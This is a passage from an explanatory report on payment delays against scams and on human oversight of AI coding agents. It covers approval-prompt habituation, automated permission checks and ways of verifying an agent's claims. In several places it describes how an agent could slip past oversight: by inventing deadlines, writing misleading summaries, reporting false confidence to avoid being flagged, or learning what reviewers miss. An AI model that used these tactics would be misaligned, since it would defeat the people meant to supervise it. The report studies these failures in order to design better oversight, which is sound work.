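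Frontier names the reimbursement requirement as a key driver. Banks said it led them to improve their controls, including payment holds, and those with the worst records improved most. Some of the improvement at those banks might have happened anyway, since unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Slides from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) appear to list the delay power as outside the evaluation's scope. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of payment holds.

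UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that losses to these scams rose by 19% in 2025. The two figures differ mainly because Frontier counts scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counts them by the date the bank closed the claim. Investment scams can take 18 months to be discovered, so many of those in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably happened before the new rules. Frontier's method is better for comparing scams before and after the rules, but it can't yet show whether investment scams have fallen.

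Some fraud may also have moved to payments sent abroad, which neither the reimbursement requirement nor the delay power covers. Losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier found some evidence that fraudsters were asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

In Singapore, scam losses fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, the first January-to-June period with the 24-hour hold. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%, compared with 14.4% for all cases, as one would expect if a hold on large transfers worked. But the average loss among victims aged 65 and over rose by about a fifth, and Singapore introduced many other measures around the same time, including caning for scammers and limits on SIM cards.

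The fall may also shrink as more victims come forward. In October 2025, the banks' association cited a police figure of a 12.6% fall in losses in the first half of that year. The police now put that fall at 4.3%.

Banks and police also publish estimates of averted losses, which are weaker evidence than recorded losses because they depend on guesses about what victims would otherwise have paid. Singapore's major banks claim that their security measures averted S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025, before the 24-hour hold existed. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) credits a two-month operation with averting more than S$38 million in losses. That is roughly S$63,000 per attempt, compared with an average recorded loss of about S$24,000 in the first half of 2026. The police may have concentrated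 on the largest scams, or the estimate may be too high.

### Honest payments that have to wait

These loss figures don't measure how many people cancelled a payment during a hold or how many legitimate payments were delayed. The Monetary Authority told Parliament that "a substantial number" of flagged payments turn out to be legitimate, but gave no count.

Payment holds are likely to cause many false alarms. Frontier estimates that scams took £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments after the reimbursement requirement began. If a bank held 90% of the scam money and only 1% of the legitimate money, then for every £1 million sent it would hold about £104 of scam money and £10,000 of legitimate money, so about 99% of the money on hold would be legitimate. Real detection systems may do better or worse, but when a harm is rare, even a fairly accurate system will often raise false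 alarms. The same would be true of a system that checks an agent's requests if the agent rarely makes harmful ones.

Delays can inconvenience customers making legitimate payments. The banks' association advised customers to plan share purchases and other urgent payments in advance. Fintech News Singapore reports that newspaper readers complained about the hold, including one who was transferring money to their own account at another bank. Banks can't verify who owns an account elsewhere, so such transfers are still held. In Britain, Frontier found that fraud controls had made some payments slower or more troublesome, but found no clear evidence that people used Faster Payments less.

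The FCA expects British banks to record the value of each delayed payment, why and for how long they delayed it, and whether they eventually made or refused it. A bank could use these records and later reports of fraud to estimate how often its holds stop scams and how often they only hinder customers.

Evidence on warnings is just as thin. British customers must consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, and banks can refuse to reimburse those who are grossly negligent. The technical report of Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough. That low rate doesn't show that customers heed warnings, because the legal bar is high and most of the larger firms hardly ever reject claims for this reason, although one firm rejected 28% of claims by value this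 way. Testing whether the warnings work would require showing them to some customers and not others.

### Victims who reassure the bank

A hold works badly if the victim spends it helping the fraudster. The retired man's bank calls and asks whether anyone has told him to move his money. The "officer" has already warned him that the investigation is secret and given him an innocent explanation for the transfer. The man believes he is cooperating with the police, so he repeats the explanation calmly, and the bank hears a confident customer who has passed every identity check.

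The same problem makes refusing a payment less effective. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a payer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another provider. The FCA therefore clarified in its final guidance that a bank may use the delay to talk the payer out of paying by other means. Singapore's police report that victims still hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person, which holds on digital transfers cannot stop.

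Singapore has gone much further than a one-day hold for the most persistent cases. A law in force since July 2025 lets police order banks to restrict a person's accounts if they reasonably believe that person will send money to a scammer (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force*, 2025). By the end of June 2026, police had issued 18 orders for victims who still believed the scammer after officers had spoken to them.

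The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) gives the status of the first 12 orders as of mid-February. Police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. Two had ended only because they had reached the legal maximum of five extensions, and nine were still in force. These cases are extreme but fit the evidence that false beliefs can long outlast the alarm that came with them. For people in this position, a 24-hour delay is far too short, and a longer delay alone might not help either.

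### Contact, companions and call-backs

Someone other than the fraudster has to reach the victim. The bank is well placed to do so because it knows about the payment and can explain why it looks suspicious. The FCA says that banks will probably need staff who can talk to customers in real time. But the scam in the example also began with a call from someone claiming to be the bank, so a genuine call may look like part of the scam. Singapore's major banks now show a notification in their app when they call a customer, so he can tell a genuine call from a fake one.

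The bank can also reach people who don't yet know that they are victims. In three operations in the first half of 2026, Singapore's police and banks sent text messages to more than 9,180 such people, and the police estimate that this averted over S$99.5 million in losses. The figure has the same weakness as other estimates of averted losses, but contacting victims first does have an advantage, because a victim who is sure that the scammer is a police officer has no reason to ask for help.

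A trusted person may notice signs of fraud that the victim has missed. Members of Singapore's Central Provident Fund, the national retirement savings scheme, can name up to two people to receive copies of notifications about important transactions. The fraudster may never have spoken to these people, so they don't start out believing his story. But they only receive information, so the arrangement depends on whether they read it in time and can persuade the victim to listen.

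The most direct way to check for an impersonator is to end the conversation and call the supposed sender on a number from a bank card, an old invoice or another source that the fraudster didn't supply. Replying to the suspicious message or calling the number in it would just reach the fraudster again.

Police reports suggest that this check works when people make it. In 391 cases in the first half of 2026, fraudsters used the WhatsApp account of someone the victim knew to ask for money. Victims typically discovered the fraud after paying, when they checked with the account's real owner. Employees who pay a false supplier often find out the same way, or when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. These reports leave out people who called first and never paid, so they can't show how much a call-back reduces losses.

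Many people seek a second opinion when one is easy to get. Singapore's ScamShield helpline receives about 500 calls a day, and about 84% of its calls have come from people checking whether something was a scam. Those callers already had doubts, but the retired man has none, and neither does an employee who thinks she is paying a regular supplier. Her company can require a call-back for every change of bank details, whether or not the request seems suspicious, and hold the payment until someone has made the call.

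## Why people stop reading approval prompts

A finance employee may check a few changes of bank details a week, but a developer working with an AI agent can face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions. If she has stopped reading them by the time a dangerous action comes up, the agent will get her approval without inventing a deadline to rush her.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

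The largest test of how closely people read these prompts comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.)

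Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An AI model reviewing the same commands in the testers' place blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People would have been a poor backup for the check, since they refused only six of the 116 commands that it allowed.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. About 17% refused the dangerous command when it came early, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Part of this drop may have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts. The decline also can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command even near the start.

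Anthropic's testers may have brought the habit of not reading prompts from their ordinary work, or cared less because they weren't working on their own projects. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people doing a banking task saw increasingly alarming signs that it was unsafe to continue. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better than the testers, but it is unclear by how much.

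Anthropic was also justifying a product change with the study. A week after publishing it, the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. That is a good reason for an independent replication, although small design choices alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group that decided on each action individually stopped about 60% of those seven. They had only 18 prompts to read, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, so they had good reason to stay alert.

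### Rejecting plans but not commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of the requests were probably sound, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they evidently don't agree to everything.

The difference between the two figures suggests that people think harder about a request when they can see its purpose. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because a user may reject a plan if she prefers another approach, while a command to run some tests leaves little to disagree with.

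A typical permission prompt doesn't show the purpose of the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the approver less information than a plan or a preview of the changes would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

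An agent's plan can leave out important steps, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat it as an accurate guide to what the agent will do. For example, a plan to "repair the billing records" might not mention that one step deletes a table. If an engineer approves only the plan, another safeguard has to stop any steps that depart from it.

An agent can also ask for approval at a few points within a task, instead of at every step or only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places these checks by weighing the time a person spends checking against the time she would spend redoing work if she found a mistake late. Of 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes, 39 preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks.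 But the model assumes that the person can redo the work, and she can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

People can still approve many unwanted actions when they are asked less often. Another group in Yan's experiment first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet the group stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when asked. The groups differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts.

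### How habituation develops

Habituation is the decline in people's attention to a prompt as they see it repeatedly. It is different from tiredness. Even a well-rested engineer may click through a familiar prompt, because she has learned from hundreds of earlier ones that nothing bad happens.

The problem is much older than AI agents. In a 2007 list of research on warnings, Egelman cites a 1983 paper by Donald Norman for the observation that people are more likely to ignore a warning the more often it appears. Later studies found the same with web browsers. People tended to ignore warnings about insecure connections, often out of habit. In one experiment that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe, most people clicked "OK" on pop-up warnings whether they were real or fake.

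Habituation can begin almost immediately. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes a brain-imaging study that found a "dramatic drop" in visual processing after the second exposure to a warning. People who process a warning less may still decide correctly, because familiar things take less work to recognise, but they are less likely to notice when its text has changed.

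Vance, Kirwan and colleagues point out in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that most experiments on habituation cover a single session. Code review records cover months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to open-source projects. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

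Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it. Either way, a long gap between a request and its approval is not evidence that anyone used the time to check the request. The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, while they wrote less about the code. The proposals were probably sitting in a queue.

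In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These answers may overstate how closely people look, because someone who has stopped reading prompts can't notice that a request is unexpected.

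*Oversight Has a Capacity*, which argues that asking more often can make a system less safe, turns this decline into a formula. If a person has already reviewed n requests and can handle C of them before her attention slips, then:

chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 requests, and a fifth after 65. In a simulation with 125 agent actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when she reviewed every action. Under the best setting, she reviewed only 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

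*Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes this decline and doesn't measure it in people. Anthropic's testers also got worse, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. If real approvers are similar, showing fewer prompts won't be enough, and the remaining prompts will have to work better.

### Dialogs that block the click

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several ways to make people look at the most important text in a dialog. Some designs only highlighted the text. Others also disabled the risky button until a few seconds had passed or the person had interacted with the text, but the button to refuse always worked.

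In their first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were evaluating online games saw what looked like a Windows request to install software. The listed publisher was either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed the genuine software and 61% the suspicious software, so the misspelt name made almost no difference. Another version drew a moving highlight towards the publisher's name and blocked the install button for five seconds. This roughly halved installs of the suspicious software, to 31%, while 60% still installed the genuine software.

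A longer delay was no better. In the second experiment, a game requested either a harmless permission or access to every file on the computer. Raising the delay from five seconds to ten lowered approval of the dangerous permission from 27% to 19%, but approval of the harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. The extra five seconds seem only to have made people less willing to approve either request. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so this result is tentative.

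The third experiment tested habituation directly. Participants had five minutes to answer as many identical dialogs as they could by clicking "Yes". Halfway through, the text changed to an instruction to click "No" to finish early. The table shows how many clicked "No" the first time the new text appeared.

| Design | Responded at once |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary dialog | 14% |
| Bright colours, no blocking | 15% |
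| Moving highlight, then swipe the mouse over the text | 44% |
| Moving highlight, then text that reappears gradually | 56% |
| Swipe the mouse over the text | 58% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second delay | 59% |
| Retype the text | 74% |

Bright colours worked fairly well in the first experiment, when people saw the dialog only once, but failed after repetition. Every design that blocked the click did much better. However, these participants weren't making security decisions, and those annoyed by the blocking may have been more eager to try "No".

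Everyone in that experiment was already habituated when the text changed, so it couldn't show how much effectiveness each design had lost through repetition. A year later, *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that saw the dialog only a few times. With an ordinary dialog, habituation cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the attention-drawing designs also became less effective. Only the two that forced people to interact with the changed text, as swiping or retyping does, showed no decline.

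This is probably because people have to look at a name to retype it, but they can look away during a five-second delay. Retyping was also the slowest design. The median time for swiping fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt to under five with practice.

### A countdown on every prompt

A short countdown before every approval, the obvious way to apply these results, would probably become part of the routine. The engineer would soon learn how long it lasts and look at another window until the button works. The experiments that support short delays lasted minutes, while she would face the countdown every working day.

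A short delay on every prompt is also an inefficient use of time. Five seconds on each of 200 prompts a day adds up to about 17 minutes, but no single pause is long enough to read a log or call a colleague. A single 17-minute delay on the day's most dangerous request would take the same total time and allow an independent check. A thirty-minute delay on all 200 prompts, however, would add up to 100 hours. Long delays are practical only when prompts are rare, which is also when people are more likely to still be reading them.

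Frequent approval prompts give people a reason to turn them off. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

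A rare prompt should look different from routine ones, because habituation can carry over to notices that look alike. An engineer who has approved 200 harmless requests might approve a request to delete the production database without reading it, because it looks like the others.

### Whether automated checks should replace most prompts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Approvers pay less attention when prompts are repeated. As the agent does more of the work, they also practise their own skills less and lose track of what is happening in the system. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As an automated system becomes more capable, its human operators become less prepared for the rare cases that still need them.

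They add that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident, oversimplified summaries. It could also learn which problems people tend to miss.

Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference shows that the approver's job is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Their argument that people will suffer a lasting loss of skill relies largely on evidence from other kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and users' own reports, so it is more speculative than their argument about repeated prompts.

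Anthropic accepts that repeated prompts wear people down, but it responds by removing most of them. In Claude Code, an automated check lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the agent invents urgency by claiming in its explanation that payments will fail in ten minutes, the claim never reaches the check. A human approver usually has to judge the action and the agent's argument together.

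In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because some file edits never went through the check.

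Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so other differences between the sessions could explain some of the gap.

Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe. He notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

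The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but only for properties that don't require judgement, with people reviewing related actions in batches. Anthropic's check goes further by judging whether the user has consented, and most of its mistakes are in those judgements. The company concedes that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, a category that includes the billing engineer's database change.

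The check could make room for longer delays. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. An engineer who answers all 1,000 prompts and catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions stops one or two. A check that catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the safe ones would send her about nine dangerous actions and four harmless ones. If she saw only those 13, each could wait thirty minutes, and she would have good reason to read them. One dangerous action would still run unreviewed. These rates come from different tests, and no experiment here measured how well people judge requests that a check has already flagged.

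Mitchell and colleagues would predict that she might also lose some practice if the other 987 prompts were removed, though she gets little from prompts she doesn't read. They suggest that people should regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills, and that employers should plant known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them. An employer could run a test similar to Anthropic's by occasionally substituting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how many engineers approve it.

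## How the waiting time should be used

If an automated check cut the engineer's prompts to a handful a day, she could spend thirty minutes on each. But she may not use the time a delay gives her. The essay-writing study by Su and colleagues is the experiment that best separates waiting from thinking. One group had to argue a position before the AI would write text for them, while another only had to wait for the same length of time.

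Until the text generator became available, the first group ("Engage-to-Unlock") and the second ("time-matched") could still ask the AI for questions and guidance. A third group had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and a fourth had no AI. The table covers the three groups with AI, including how they later judged passages without AI help.

| | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched | Ordinary chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
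| Prompts sent while writing | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Minutes spent writing | 28.0 | 27.6 | 23.3 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 17.4 | 20.3 | 22.2 |
| Flawed passages spotted and correctly classified | 44% | 45% | 38% |

Having to argue first made people faster at judging passages, but no better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Engage-to-Unlock participants correctly classified 90% of the flaws they spotted, significantly more than the 78% in the ordinary chatbot group. The time-matched group classified 84% correctly, and its difference from Engage-to-Unlock fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). An approver who became faster in this way would still let through as many harmful actions as before.

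Su and colleagues suggest that people who engage with a subject early understand it better and so need less time to judge it later. Early thinking can't be the whole explanation, because the group without AI had to develop every argument themselves and still took 21.0 minutes over the passages.

The comparison with the time-matched group is weakened by the separate recruitment and by a timer fault, which kept 14 of the group's 94 members from getting the text generator they were due. The group still shows what people do with a delay when nothing is required of them. Of the 60 who did get the generator, 38 had not yet written down a position and an argument for it, and 16 of those 38 had written nothing.

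### Earlier experiments on waiting and committing

Some earlier results were more favourable to waiting. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how quickly an algorithm gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. When the advice came slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less, so they seem to have got better at telling good advice from bad. In interviews, participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

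Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared waiting for an AI's suggestion with answering before seeing it. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked for it.

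When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the three other designs followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, still less than the 49% for people with no AI on the same questions. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people using the three designs did no better than those who saw the suggestion at once.

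Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between making participants wait and having them answer first. However, each participant tried only two of nine designs, so each design had fewer than 50 people, and the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Buçinca's participants could look at the meal during the 30-second wait, and only the AI's answer was delayed. This may explain why that wait succeeded, while waiting before seeing the options had no effect in the experiment by Imas and colleagues. The difference suggests showing the engineer the proposed action immediately and delaying the agent's recommendation.

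Participants rated the three designs as more complex, and those who most liked or trusted the system they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its approval step by user satisfaction might therefore choose a weak one. The benefits were uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, the share who got both the ingredient and its best replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

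### How people interpret a pause

A delay can also change what people think of the AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 240 people used a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. The delay had no detectable effect on how they used it. But they rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.1 out of 7) than after 2 seconds (5.8), although all the answers came from the same model. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five mentioned using the time, for instance to reread the instructions.

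Older research found the opposite. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found, across seven studies with 1,928 people, that people considered slow predictions less accurate when they came from an algorithm but more accurate when they came from a person. Perhaps people now judge a chatbot's pauses more as they would a person's, but the tasks differed too much to be sure.

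An approver could make the same mistake and assume that a request that took thirty minutes to reach the "approve" stage was carefully analyzed for thirty minutes. The software should display a notice that the wait is company policy and doesn't indicate how carefully the agent worked.

### Friction when a model is unsure

Another approach adds friction only when a model is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this "selective friction". In their version, the person always sees the model's prediction, and a yellow flag appears if the uncertainty reaches a threshold. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H. If the model assigns probability p to one of two outcomes, then:

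H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 when the model gives both outcomes a 50% chance, and 0 when it is certain. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the flag would appear whenever p was between about 11% and 89%.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction, for legal reasons, to "selective abstention", which hides uncertain predictions and leaves the person to decide alone. Models are often less certain about groups that are under-represented in their data, so abstention would send members of those groups through a different decision process more often, which could amount to discrimination under British law. Sargeant and colleagues say it is uncertain whether friction also leads to better decisions.

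In experiments, singling out the cases where the AI is unsure has helped little. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure, and this did no better than showing the suggestion and explanation alone. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, giving people extra time for low-confidence cases hardly helped either.

Selective friction is harder still to apply to an agent that is trying to get approval. Sargeant and colleagues assume that the uncertainty estimates are accurate overall and that nobody has manipulated them. An agent that supplies its own estimate could avoid being flagged by reporting 99% confidence. A separate model could make the estimate, but it would miss mistakes that both models were confident about. It is therefore reasonable to add friction when the estimated uncertainty is high, but a low estimate is a poor reason to remove it.

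### Writing a judgement before reading the agent's case

The engineer can use the start of the delay to form her own opinion before the agent tries to persuade her. The software would show her the task as a colleague originally assigned it, the exact command, and the tables it would change. She would write down what she expects the command to do, what could go wrong, and whether she would approve it. She would see the agent's reasons and its deadline only after that.

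Suppose that before reading the agent's case, the approver writes, "This deletes the old invoices table. Approve only if nothing still uses it." She then reads the case, in which the agent claims that the table has been unused for a year. Because she has already identified this as the fact that matters, she is more likely to check it than if she had first read it in the middle of a fluent explanation.

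The software has to generate the initial description itself. If the agent writes it, or can put its arguments in comments inside the command, the engineer will read the agent's case from the start.

Committing first is probably not enough on its own. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who answered first presumably started out about as accurate as people with no AI. If so, the results suggest that many of them gave up a correct answer once they saw the AI's wrong one. The engineer could make the same mistake at the end of her wait. To prevent this, a rule could let her change a refusal to an approval only if she records which fact changed her mind and where she checked it. No experiment here has tested such a rule, and it would also make mistaken refusals harder to correct.

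Asking reviewers questions about the agent's plan is a weaker substitute. The closest test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

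People who answered questions about assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from those who answered no questions. But in a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were about half as high with questions about assumptions as with no questions. These inconsistent results don't support the suggestion by Mitchell and colleagues that an approver should be asked which assumption her approval rests on. They don't refute it either, because the participants were reviewing routine writing and had little to lose.

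### Checking the facts and the deadline

Thinking harder about a false summary can make the engineer more likely to get the answer wrong, as the drift-diffusion model shows for misleading evidence. She needs to identify the claims her decision depends on and check each against a source that the agent does not control.

| The agent's claim | Not independent | Independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments will fail at 14:10 | A log extract in the request | The payment provider's status page, which she opens herself |
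| Nothing uses this table | The agent's search results | The database's access records, or the team that owns the table |
| A backup exists | The agent's report that the backup finished | Restoring a few records to a test system |
| The head of finance asked for this | A quoted message | A call to the number in the staff directory |

A source's independence depends on who can change it. If the agent can write to the monitoring system, a graph from that system is no more reliable than the agent's own claim. A second AI model adds little if it sees only the first agent's summary. The last check in the table is the call-back that protects companies from false invoices. The student who exposed the malicious code on GitHub settled his doubts in a similar way, by running the code.

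The deadline is worth checking separately, because it determines how much time there is for the other checks. The engineer can ask exactly what will fail, when, and whether anyone can repair it afterwards. In the billing example, she might look at the payment system and find within two minutes that nothing is close to failing. If so, the agent was wrong about the deadline and may be wrong about the change too.

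Reviewers can miss errors even when they have a good source. Participants in Su and colleagues' study had the source summaries next to the passages and unlimited time, yet they spotted only about half of the flawed passages. They had to find an unknown error in 150 words of plausible text. A question like "Has anything read this table since January?" is much easier to answer, because it only requires looking up a date in a record. It therefore seems sensible to turn a request into a few specific questions before checking it, though the study did not test this.

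### Asking a second person

The engineer could also use the delay to find a colleague who must agree before the change can run. Two-person rules are common in safety-critical work, and hospitals have studied them most closely. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these. Nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as her own calculation of the dose.

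The required checks had no significant association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). However, the interval includes a useful reduction, and 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independence helps. The main finding is that a rule requiring two people doesn't produce two separate judgements.

When a double-check was optional, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses, and errors were less likely for those doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). People may check more carefully when they have a reason to, but the nurses who asked for a check may also have been more careful to begin with, which could explain the difference.

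Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes. An older study, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Together, these figures imply about 120 hours of checking for each error prevented. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it shows why a second approver makes more sense for a few dangerous actions than for every prompt.

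Double-checking may be weakest in an emergency. During the simulated emergencies in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses came to double-check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error. An engineer who asks a colleague for a check five minutes before a supposed deadline may get one that is about as poor.

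A 2019 review found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with single-checking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, agrees in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies are lacking, but defends the judicious use of independent checks. The two positions are compatible, since most of the disappointing evidence concerns checks that weren't independent.

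### Why two readers of one summary are not independent

Suppose the engineer and her colleague both read the agent's summary, and either can stop the change. A summary that misleads one of them will probably mislead the other. If each misses 44% of harmful requests, they will probably both miss more than the 19% (0.44 × 0.44) expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Say that 30% of harmful requests come with a false summary that convinces everyone who relies on it. For the other 70%, each reader misses one in five, independently of the other. The share of harmful requests that get through is then:

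one reader: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%

two readers: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 33%

Even ten readers would let through 30% of harmful requests, because none of them can detect the convincing false summaries. Suppose instead that the colleague ignores the summary, examines the database herself, and misses one harmful request in five regardless of what the agent wrote. Then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2², or about 9%, would get past both of them. Adding one person with a separate source of information therefore catches far more harmful requests than adding nine people who read the same summary.

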